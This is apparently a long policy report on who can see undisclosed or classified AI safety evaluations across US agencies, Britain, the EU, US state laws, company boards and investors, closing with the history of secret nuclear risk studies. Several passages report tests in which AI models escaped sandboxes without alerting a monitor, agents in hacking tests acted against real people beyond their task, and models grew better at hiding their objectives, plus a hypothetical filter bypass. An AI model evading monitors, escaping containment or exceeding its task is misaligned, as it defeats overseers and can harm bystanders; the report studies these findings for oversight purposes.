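The government's best reply starts with those security measures. An unreleased model with strong hacking abilities is worth stealing, and a document listing where it must be kept, who may use it and how they get access could help a thief. A foreign intelligence service could also use the names of trusted partners to target organizations that have the model, and criminals could use them to work out which banks or power companies don't have it yet. Finally, the scheme depends on the labs' cooperation, and they might stop sending the government their customer lists if a lawsuit could make those lists public.

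These arguments justify redacting the seven-page framework, perhaps heavily, but they do not explain why the agencies could release none of it. The framework presumably has to define a covered model, and it may set out what companies agree to and what happens if they disagree with the government. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), basic questions like these were still open in October, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

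The judge could read this framework in private in half an hour to test the claim that nothing in it can be separated for release. That claim is harder to check in many secrecy cases because the disputed records run to thousands of pages.

### The rule against classifying to hide mistakes

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection. The ban on restraining competition could matter here, because smaller developers complain that they can't see rules their rivals have read.

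An outsider can rarely enforce the rule. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a requester has to argue instead that a record is not "properly classified" under Exemption 1. The rule also depends on motive. A report that a test was badly run may embarrass an agency and also reveal a real weakness in a model, and a judge who finds the security reason plausible will usually uphold the secrecy. To prove a bad motive, the requester would need emails or testimony from inside the agency, and judges seldom let requesters seek such evidence in FOIA cases.

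People with access to classified information can challenge its classification, and the order encourages them to. Officials who knowingly break the rules can face sanctions, but sanctions seem to be very rare. In 2011 William Leonard, who had once run the office that oversees classification across the government, complained that the NSA had classified a document with no secrets in it. Leonard had read the document, but the office still rejected his complaint.

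### Asking for results instead of rules

If Protect Democracy won on every point, the public would get the rules for early access and the names of the trusted partners, but no test results. The lawsuit doesn't seek any, and neither the NSA nor NIST is a defendant.

Anyone who requested the classified results would have a harder case. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, which gives it a strong claim under Exemption 3 even if a judge doubts the classification. The NNSA could use the same exemption for Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act requires it to keep that information secret.

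The unclassified evaluations that CAISI finished but did not publish are a better target. NIST could still withhold a developer's confidential data, and it could call an unfinished report a draft. But it would struggle to find an exemption for a list of which models already on sale CAISI had tested, and when, because the list would contain no advice and few secrets that a company still had reason to keep.

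## How do Britain, the European Union and US states handle undisclosed findings?

Britain's AI testers publish some information that an American would have to sue to get, including results for named models. The European Union requires developers to report confidentially to a regulator, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety documents. These arrangements all work less well when a government has classified the finding.

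### What Britain's testers publish

AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, in July 2026, when the government broke up the old science department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. It has no power to demand a model. It tests models before and after release in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to an answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

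British ministers are fairly open about which models AISI has tested. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had early access to Mythos and Fable, which very few other organisations had, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI has become more willing to name the models behind its results. When it published its first results in May 2024, it referred to the models by colours. In December 2025 it released its first public overview of its work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the overview as covering two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry. The overview drew on more than 30 models but gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers could learn that models in general were getting better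 at helping with laboratory work, but not how much each one helped.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), released on December 2, is much more specific. Companies use monitors, often AI models themselves, to watch what an AI agent does and stop it before it causes harm. The institute used its pre-release tests to track how easily monitors could catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the announcement, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

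In one experiment, the testers had models try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

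AISI also disclosed how it arrived at the 45%. It tested a pre-release version of the model with the safeguards off and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Readers can therefore work out that the model escaped unnoticed in about one run in six (45% of the remaining 36%), provided it refused about equally often in every sandbox.

The newest model in the experiment scored 32%. AISI gave only its code name, DERWENT, and did not name its developer. By contrast, when the NNSA tested Claude, the public knew the company and the tester but not the result. Withholding the developer's name is reasonable before a release, but it means that a member of Parliament who finds the score alarming doesn't know which company to question, and customers can't tell whether they will soon be using the model.

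AISI has also disclosed a problem with its own testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by October 1 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about the incident and noted that AISI had published its investigation.

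On November 30 the prime minister's office released a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had written the day before. The quick release suggests that AISI wrote it for the public. The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

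Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, so this openness depends on AISI and the ministers above it. Ministers could end it with an instruction, much as the White House did with CAISI's reports. AISI also needs developers' goodwill to get access to models, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not given AISI access before release, and wanted the next government to identify any that had refused.

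### Which committee can ask for the rest?

Select committees of the House of Commons normally follow one department each and do most of their questioning in public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is the most active on AI safety. It formally examines the department of the same name, not the Cabinet Office, but Narayan is a minister in both, and the committee has gone beyond that remit. The chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, has also written to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), warned him that she intended to publish his reply.

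Britain's Business and Trade Committee asked AISI for a meeting in July 2026. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, the committee's chair complained that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne, 2026). American committees face a similar problem, though the delay in Britain ended within three months.

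AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence in public on October 13, alongside the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard first from four AI researchers and safety specialists, then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and last from the officials (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). The first panel included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and members put its evidence directly to the companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This is a good way to question people about work the committee can't inspect, because each later panel has to answer the one before it. Senior officials admitted to Byrne that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

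*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, lists ten gaps in Britain's system, including no legal power to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a release. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee has examined how AISI works but has not publicly checked any of AISI's findings against the test records.

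A House of Commons select committee would struggle to obtain an undisclosed AI evaluation if ministers objected. Select committees can call for people and papers, but civil servants answer on their ministers' behalf, and only the full House can order the government to produce documents. In February 2026 the House used this power to demand papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. Papers the government considered too sensitive to publish were to go to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). A majority of MPs could use the same procedure to demand an AI evaluation.

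The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the only parliamentary committee whose members routinely read secret material. It has nine members from both Houses and oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and certain other parts of the government, according to an ISC press notice (2026). The prime minister nominates the members, with some consultation with the leader of the opposition, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. Parliament then appoints them.

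A 2013 law and a memorandum agreed with the prime minister define the remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). In March 2026, the committee's website did not list the AI Security Institute (AISI) among the bodies it oversees. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office doesn't automatically put it under the ISC's oversight, because the committee covers only certain parts of that department, such as the National Security Secretariat. The ISC could ask GCHQ about any help GCHQ gave AISI with a hacking test, but to examine the whole test it would probably need a change to the memorandum. The committee has announced no inquiry into AI evaluations.

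The ISC is also weaker than its access suggests. The Cabinet Office controls its staff and money, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) has objected that an oversight body should not be "beholden to" an organisation it oversees. If AISI came within its remit, the ISC would be examining testers who work for the department that pays its staff. The government agreed in 2026 to increase the committee's budget (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). The ISC cannot summon witnesses, and ministers can refuse it information. When an MP asked whether the government would give it the power to summon witnesses, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2013 law was designed to ensure it had the access it needed (Parallel Parliament).

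Before the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) publishes a report, the prime minister decides whether any of it would harm the agencies' work and can have that material taken out. By convention this takes ten days. The ISC sent the prime minister its report on Iran on March 27, 2025, and asked for a reply by April 6, but the public version came out only in July (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The law requires the ISC to say whether it has left anything out, so readers know when something is missing. Readers get no such notice when AISI decides not to publish a result.

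A third body, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill on September 14, 2026. It wants one regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The bill would not necessarily lead to the disclosure of any secret test. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to redress. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since focused on an international deal, which he hopes to reach through the G20 in 2027.

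### What developers tell Brussels

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also test the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

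A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office two main documents:

- a framework, which explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable;
- a model report for each new model, with the results of its tests, its reasons for going ahead, and any reports from outside evaluators.

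The model report must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, so officials may first read about a danger on the day the public gets the model. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

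The AI Office reads the full model report, except for anything the developer blacks out because a national security law that applies to it requires that. If the NNSA gave Anthropic a classified warning about a Claude model, Anthropic would have to leave the warning out of its report to the AI Office. European officials would then make decisions about the model with less information than the company had.

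In principle, the AI Office could repeat an American hacking test without seeing the American results. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Repeating a test for nuclear risks would be much harder, because France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons. France could help, but the Commission can't compel it to, because the Act leaves national security to the member states and the EU treaties let a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

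The public gets less information. Under the code, developers should publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and classified information. People in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or public security.

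The European Parliament helped write the Act but gave itself no right to read the model reports. Its members can put written questions to the Commission and call officials to hearings, and a quarter of them together can propose a committee of inquiry. A 2010 agreement with the Commission set out how members could see confidential papers, if necessary in a secure reading room. Parliament would therefore have to negotiate access to any model report, and an agreement with the Commission could not give it passages that an American developer had already blacked out.

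### Three state laws

California's SB 53 makes more of the information public. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

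Developers send other information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain the summaries or incident reports under California's records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year.

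New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They will deal with a new office in the state's financial regulator, which has long experience of reading companies' confidential files. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

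Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has similar aims and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement no other state has. An auditor could compare a company's published account with its internal records, which neither the public nor most legislators can do.

Both California and New York allow redactions. In California, a developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. These grounds are broad, and the developer applies them itself. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The description is somewhat like an entry in a Vaughn index, but the developer must provide it without being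 sued.

### Could a state law bring out a secret federal finding?

California cannot make a developer publish a federal secret, such as a confidential NNSA finding that its new model gives real help with one step in building a nuclear weapon. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement might exempt even unclassified results from disclosure.

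Under the law, the public could still learn that a finding exists. If the company treated the NNSA's test as part of its own risk assessment, it would have to summarise the result or state that it was withholding it and explain why. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. After such a warning, the company could stay silent about nuclear weapons, but telling the public that its model posed no nuclear danger would be a legal risk. The duty to report incidents would probably not lead to further disclosure, since it mostly concerns actual harm, and a bad test result is not an incident.

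The early evidence is discouraging. The Opus 4.6 system card came out a month after SB 53 took effect, and its nuclear paragraph had hardly changed.

State laws should work better for hacking than for nuclear weapons, because developers run their own hacking tests. If the NSA secretly found that a model could break into power companies' networks, the developer might well find something similar and would have to publish at least a summary. The public would then learn about the danger without anyone disclosing the NSA's result. This cannot happen with nuclear weapons as long as companies leave all the testing to the government. An Illinois auditor could perhaps confirm that the NNSA had sent a company results, but would need a clearance and the government's permission to read any that were classified.

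All of this assumes that Congress does not pass the House draft that would override the state laws.

| Finding | Who reads it in full | Who reads a summary | Who can compel more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of a model | AISI and the officials and developers it shares the result with | The public, if AISI publishes one | The House of Commons, by a vote |
| A secret assessment by GCHQ | GCHQ and ministers; the ISC, unless a minister refuses | The public, if the ISC reports on it and the prime minister clears the text | The House of Commons, by a vote |
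| A developer's model report in the EU | The AI Office, except for parts that national security law removes | The public, in some cases | The European Commission |
| A developer's own risk assessment under state law | The developer; in Illinois, probably an auditor from 2028 | The public, with redactions | The state, through the courts |
| A classified US test of the same model | Cleared US officials | The developer, if the agency agrees | Congress; none of the bodies above |

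## What can a developer's own board find out?

A company's directors help decide whether to release an AI model, and shareholders can sue them for ignoring a serious danger. But if the government has classified its findings about the model, most directors are not allowed to read them. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, normally lets a director inspect any company record relevant to the job, but federal secrecy law overrides that right. An engineer with a security clearance could read an NNSA report on Claude that a board chair without one could not.

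The barrier applies only to classified findings. When CAISI or Britain's AISI sends a developer unclassified results in confidence, the developer can normally show them to its directors. In July 2025, for instance, CAISI found flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A director would need only management's cooperation to read a result like that.

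### Clearances for a company and its officers

Before a company can hold classified information on its premises, it needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the organisation can protect that information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for clearance, on the grounds that its work requires access to classified information. A developer that only lends its models to government testers may therefore have no sponsor.

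The main rules are in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires three officers to hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior management official, usually the chief executive; the official in charge of security; and the official in charge of insider threats. The senior management official must stay "fully informed" of the company's classified operations and cannot delegate responsibility for them.

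The company must also list anyone else who can influence its management or its classified contracts, which in practice includes the directors. The government's security officials can require each of these people to hold a clearance, or let the company formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the director does not need classified information and will not get it. The board must also affirm that the director "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's performance of classified contracts. Another version of the resolution bars a director only from the higher levels of classified information, so the director could read Secret reports but not Top Secret ones.

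This works well enough at an ordinary defence contractor. A company that makes radar parts loses little by keeping a retired banker on its board away from the radar specifications. At an AI developer, the excluded director may vote on the safety budget and on the release of the model that the government tested. This does not strictly contradict the resolution, which covers classified contracts and not commercial releases. But the more closely a director supervises the company's work with government testers, the harder it is for the board to pass the resolution honestly.

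Each year the senior management official must certify that the other listed managers have been briefed on the company's inspection of its own security. Section 117.7 does not require anyone to brief them on the government's findings about the company's products. An excluded director could therefore receive regular reports on safes and staff training without being told that one of the company's models is dangerous.

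### Foreign owners and foreign directors

The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. Google DeepMind is based in London and has a British chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so some of the people who know its models best could not read a classified American report on them.

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence has to limit that influence before it can get a clearance. If the foreign owner has no right to a board seat, a resolution may be enough. Under the strictest arrangement, cleared Americans vote the owner's shares. A special security agreement falls between the two. It lets the owner keep a voice on the board but puts classified matters under a government security committee made up of cleared directors. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, officials must consider further measures before such a company receives "proscribed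 information", which includes Top Secret material and Restricted Data. Nuclear findings would therefore be among the hardest for the company to get.

OpenAI has a large Japanese shareholder, SoftBank, and Anthropic has taken money from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. These are minority stakes, which usually require lighter measures or none.

### Which developers have a clearance?

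The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The president later ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, in February 2026, so the clearance may no longer be in force.

OpenAI's job notices support the same conclusion but do not prove it. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes a team that supports the company's "classified and national security work". A 2025 notice on the job board of Glynn Capital, an investor, advertised a job running several secure facilities for OpenAI and managing staff clearances with the Defense Department's security agency. A company that hires for these jobs either has a facility clearance or expects one, but the notices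 do not give the clearance's level.

A developer whose model is approved to run on a classified network may still see very little of what happens there. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements to put AI from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others on its classified networks, according to DW. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. Directors who asked their own staff how the model behaved in classified use might get no answer, even from staff with clearances.

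### How a finding reaches the board

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model and finds that, with its safeguards off, it breaks into a certain type of industrial controller in six attempts out of ten. The testers also find a way of wording requests that gets past the developer's filter. The finding might then travel like this:

| Who has it | What they know | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
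| NSA testers | The success rate, the type of controller and the wording that beat the filter | Nothing |
| Cleared staff at the developer | The model is above the threshold, and the filter misses one kind of request | The success rate and the type of controller |
| Uncleared executives | The safety team wants a stronger filter and a two-week delay | The government's reason |
| Directors | Government testing is complete and the company has added safeguards | The recommended delay |

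The NSA decides whether assessments reach the developer at all, because EO 14409 directs agencies to share them with developers only "as appropriate". The NNSA has similar discretion over nuclear findings.

Cleared staff at the company may not disclose classified details, or even hint at them, to a colleague without a clearance. They can still change the filter, or advise a delay without explaining why. A chief executive who serves as senior management official should be able to hear the full reason if the agency accepts that the executive needs to know it.

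The last loss in the table has little to do with secrecy. Executives can tell the board that the safety team asked for a delay without disclosing anything classified. They may leave it out because they want to release the model on time, or because a board paper covers a dozen subjects and somebody shortened it. The directors would then read an accurate sentence that gave them no reason to ask questions. An employee who thought this dishonest could turn to the whistleblower protections, though these have gaps.

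A developer's relations with the government may also affect what the government tells it. The NSA belongs to the department that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August, but that a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the label in September and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Yet officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings. So a public dispute does not necessarily stop the government from sharing information with a developer, but the developer has no right to demand it.

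A board sometimes learns the government's view of a model through an order. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the decision, according to Fortune (2026). In such a dispute, a board has days to decide whether to comply or contest the order, and it has to judge the danger from whatever evidence officials choose to show.

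### Trusts, committees and councils

Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to protect its mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Trustees are further removed from a classified finding than directors are, because they normally learn about a model through the company.

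Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. One of the four trustees runs a national security think tank, which Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) treats as a sign that the company is too close to the state. That trustee may know which agency to ask and what a careful official answer leaves out, but such expertise does not entitle anyone to read a particular report.

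The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the chief executive and another senior officer to inform the board and the trust before releasing a model that had undergone a full assessment of its dangers. They had to send their decision to release it, the assessment and any outside feedback, which would include unclassified comments from government testers. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

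OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept the committee in its nonprofit foundation, which controls the company that builds and sells the models. The committee's chair was to receive the safety information that the company's directors got. Its early members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until 2024. However, former NSA heads have no automatic right to read the agency's new findings.

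OpenAI's structure complicates clearances, because a facility clearance belongs to a particular legal entity. If the OpenAI company holds one, its parent foundation needs its own or must accept formal exclusion from access to classified information. If the foundation is excluded, the people with the power to stop a release would be unable to read the classified evaluation results that gave the strongest reason to stop it.

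Google DeepMind relies on internal councils of executives and senior staff to review its safety assessments. The board of its parent company, Alphabet, oversees these councils along with search, advertising and many other activities. To settle a shareholder lawsuit about its conduct towards competitors, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to set up a separate board committee on risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Such a committee could ask about government tests of Google's models, but it would have many other subjects to cover.

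System cards give directors a partial check on what management tells them. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI named CAISI and AISI as testers and disclosed that AISI had found one way past every layer of the safeguards, a problem OpenAI was then fixing. A director could ask for the correspondence behind that disclosure and find out when the company learned of the problem. Google named AISI among the outside bodies that had early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025. But a director learns no more than the public does from the nuclear paragraph in Anthropic's cards. An Anthropic director should start by asking to see the "high-level metrics" the company received from the NNSA and asking whether anyone had cleared them for the whole board.

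### Is "we were not cleared to know" a defence?

In 1996, a Delaware judge considered a claim against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge approved a modest settlement but held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. The state's supreme court later said that directors fail in this duty if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it shows. Both failures involve bad faith, so directors are not liable for an honest mistake, and shareholders seldom win.

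*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding where a company's survival depends on one kind of safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over aircraft safety at Boeing, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

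An AI developer resembles Blue Bell in that nearly all its revenue comes from one family of products. A board that never asked whether the government had tested the company's models could hardly blame secrecy for not knowing. Directors do not need clearances to ask which agencies ran tests, who in the company received the results, and whether anyone objected to a release. If an agency says the answers to these questions are classified, the board can record that it asked and try to get someone cleared.

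The directors have a stronger defence if they did all this and failed only to learn the content. Courts punish bad faith, and obeying a federal secrecy law is not bad faith. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or on a board committee. Their defence would be weaker if the cleared chief executive told them there was a serious problem and they approved the release without asking more questions.

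Shareholders face a more basic difficulty, because Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law and have hesitated to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. Blue Bell operated under food safety rules, but releasing a model that the NSA considers dangerous may break no law. The state AI laws narrow this gap, because a large developer in California must now follow the safety framework it publishes. A board that let managers disregard that framework would be much easier to sue.

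Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". At a listed company, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock can sue to enforce this duty. The law protects a decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A court would therefore have to decide whether directors could be informed about a model's dangers without the government's findings. They probably could, if they had reviewed all the other available information.

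If the central evidence in a lawsuit against directors were an NSA report, the case might be dismissed before anyone decided whether they had done their job. The government can step into a case between private parties and ask a judge to exclude state secrets. In 2015, a federal judge in New York dismissed a businessman's defamation claim against an advocacy group on that ground.

### What investors learn

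About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. If that happens, investors will have more reason to care about tests by outsiders.

The prospectus also describes several of the company's clashes with the government, including the export restrictions that took Mythos and Fable offline in June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports the company's warning that similar actions could follow. An investor can estimate what another shutdown would cost, but would also want to know what government testers keep finding in the models to judge how likely one is.

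If that information is classified, Rule 171 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, forbids a company to include it in a prospectus, whatever the other disclosure rules require. The company is supposed to file a statement from the relevant agency confirming that the material is classified. If that statement were public, it would at least reveal that something was missing. A company must still disclose unclassified test results if leaving them out would make the prospectus materially misleading.

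Investors can sue directors personally over a false or misleading prospectus, and the directors' main defence is that they investigated reasonably and believed it was accurate. A director excluded from classified findings can't investigate them, so the sensible course is to avoid any reassuring statement that such findings might contradict, which protects the director but does little to inform investors.

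Shareholders who dislike the answers have little power to change the board. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the company warns in its filing that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

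### A cleared committee and cheaper remedies

The most complete remedy is a board committee of two or three cleared directors with the power to delay a release. Contractors under foreign ownership already run such committees, so companies and security officials would have an existing model to work from. The members could read the NSA's or the NNSA's report, question the company's cleared staff without executives present, and advise the other directors how to vote. Under Delaware law, the other directors could generally rely on that advice.

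The committee would be slow to set up. Clearing a director can take many months, and Anthropic's facility clearance took a year and a half. The committee would also need a secure room and at least one cleared adviser who understood AI testing. Foreign directors could not normally join. For each finding, agencies would still have to agree that the members needed to know it.

A more serious drawback is that the government would gain some influence over who oversees the company. It grants and can withdraw clearances, and courts rarely question its decisions. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and ordered clearances suspended at Krebs's employer, SentinelOne. A director who criticised the government's tests might lose access to them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes this risk more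 than theoretical. A company could reduce it by giving the committee an uncleared member who sees everything unclassified and keeps a vote if the others lose their clearances.

An agency could give one or two directors temporary access to a single urgent finding. State election officials without clearances received similar access in February 2018, when they heard a classified briefing on threats to voting. Such a briefing costs little and takes days to arrange. But the agency chooses what to present, and directors who have no adviser and take away no notes may misunderstand it.

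Even without any clearances, a board can forbid a release until the cleared senior officer certifies in writing that the company knows of no unresolved government objection, and it can ask for the certificate to go straight to the directors. If the officer refuses to sign, the board knows that there is a problem, but not what it is. The company would need to agree on the wording with the agencies beforehand, because in some cases even a refusal could reveal a secret. The certificate would be reliable only if the agency was willing to tell the officer about its objections and the officer was willing to delay a launch over them.

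Directors can also pay outsiders to repeat the tests that do not require secret knowledge. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose the results. If the evaluators reported to the board as well as to management, directors could read in full an independent account of a model's hacking and biological risks. They would still depend on the NNSA to assess nuclear risks.

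## What happened when nuclear risk assessments were kept secret?

American officials kept assessments of nuclear risk secret, but enough of the record is now public to compare how different arrangements worked. In four cases since 1964, Congress either requested the assessment or required it by law. The public learned most when people outside the programme did the assessment and Congress had insisted beforehand on their access or on a public version.

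### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made America's nuclear weapons and, from 1954, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 Congress was considering a law to limit the industry's liability for accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The AEC responded with WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. In its worst-case scenario, a reactor would lose its coolant, the safety systems would fail, and the accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC put the chance of this at about one in a million per reactor per year, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) by Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That estimate came from a poll of experts, and the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true probability.

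In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for both houses of Congress, asked for an update of the 1957 report. Reactors had since grown and contained more radioactive material, so Brookhaven's new estimates were much worse, at up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The liability law provided at most $560 million for all the victims of an accident.

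The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. Reactors had not been running for long, so a contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second method, which combined failure data with judgment, produced a most pessimistic estimate of once in 100 million years. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

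A casualty figure without a credible probability can mislead people, which was a reasonable argument for waiting. But the AEC had published the 1957 figures without one. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, attributes the silence to fear that publication would increase opposition to new reactors. Wellock's account gives this some support, because AEC leaders thought even the original study helped their critics.

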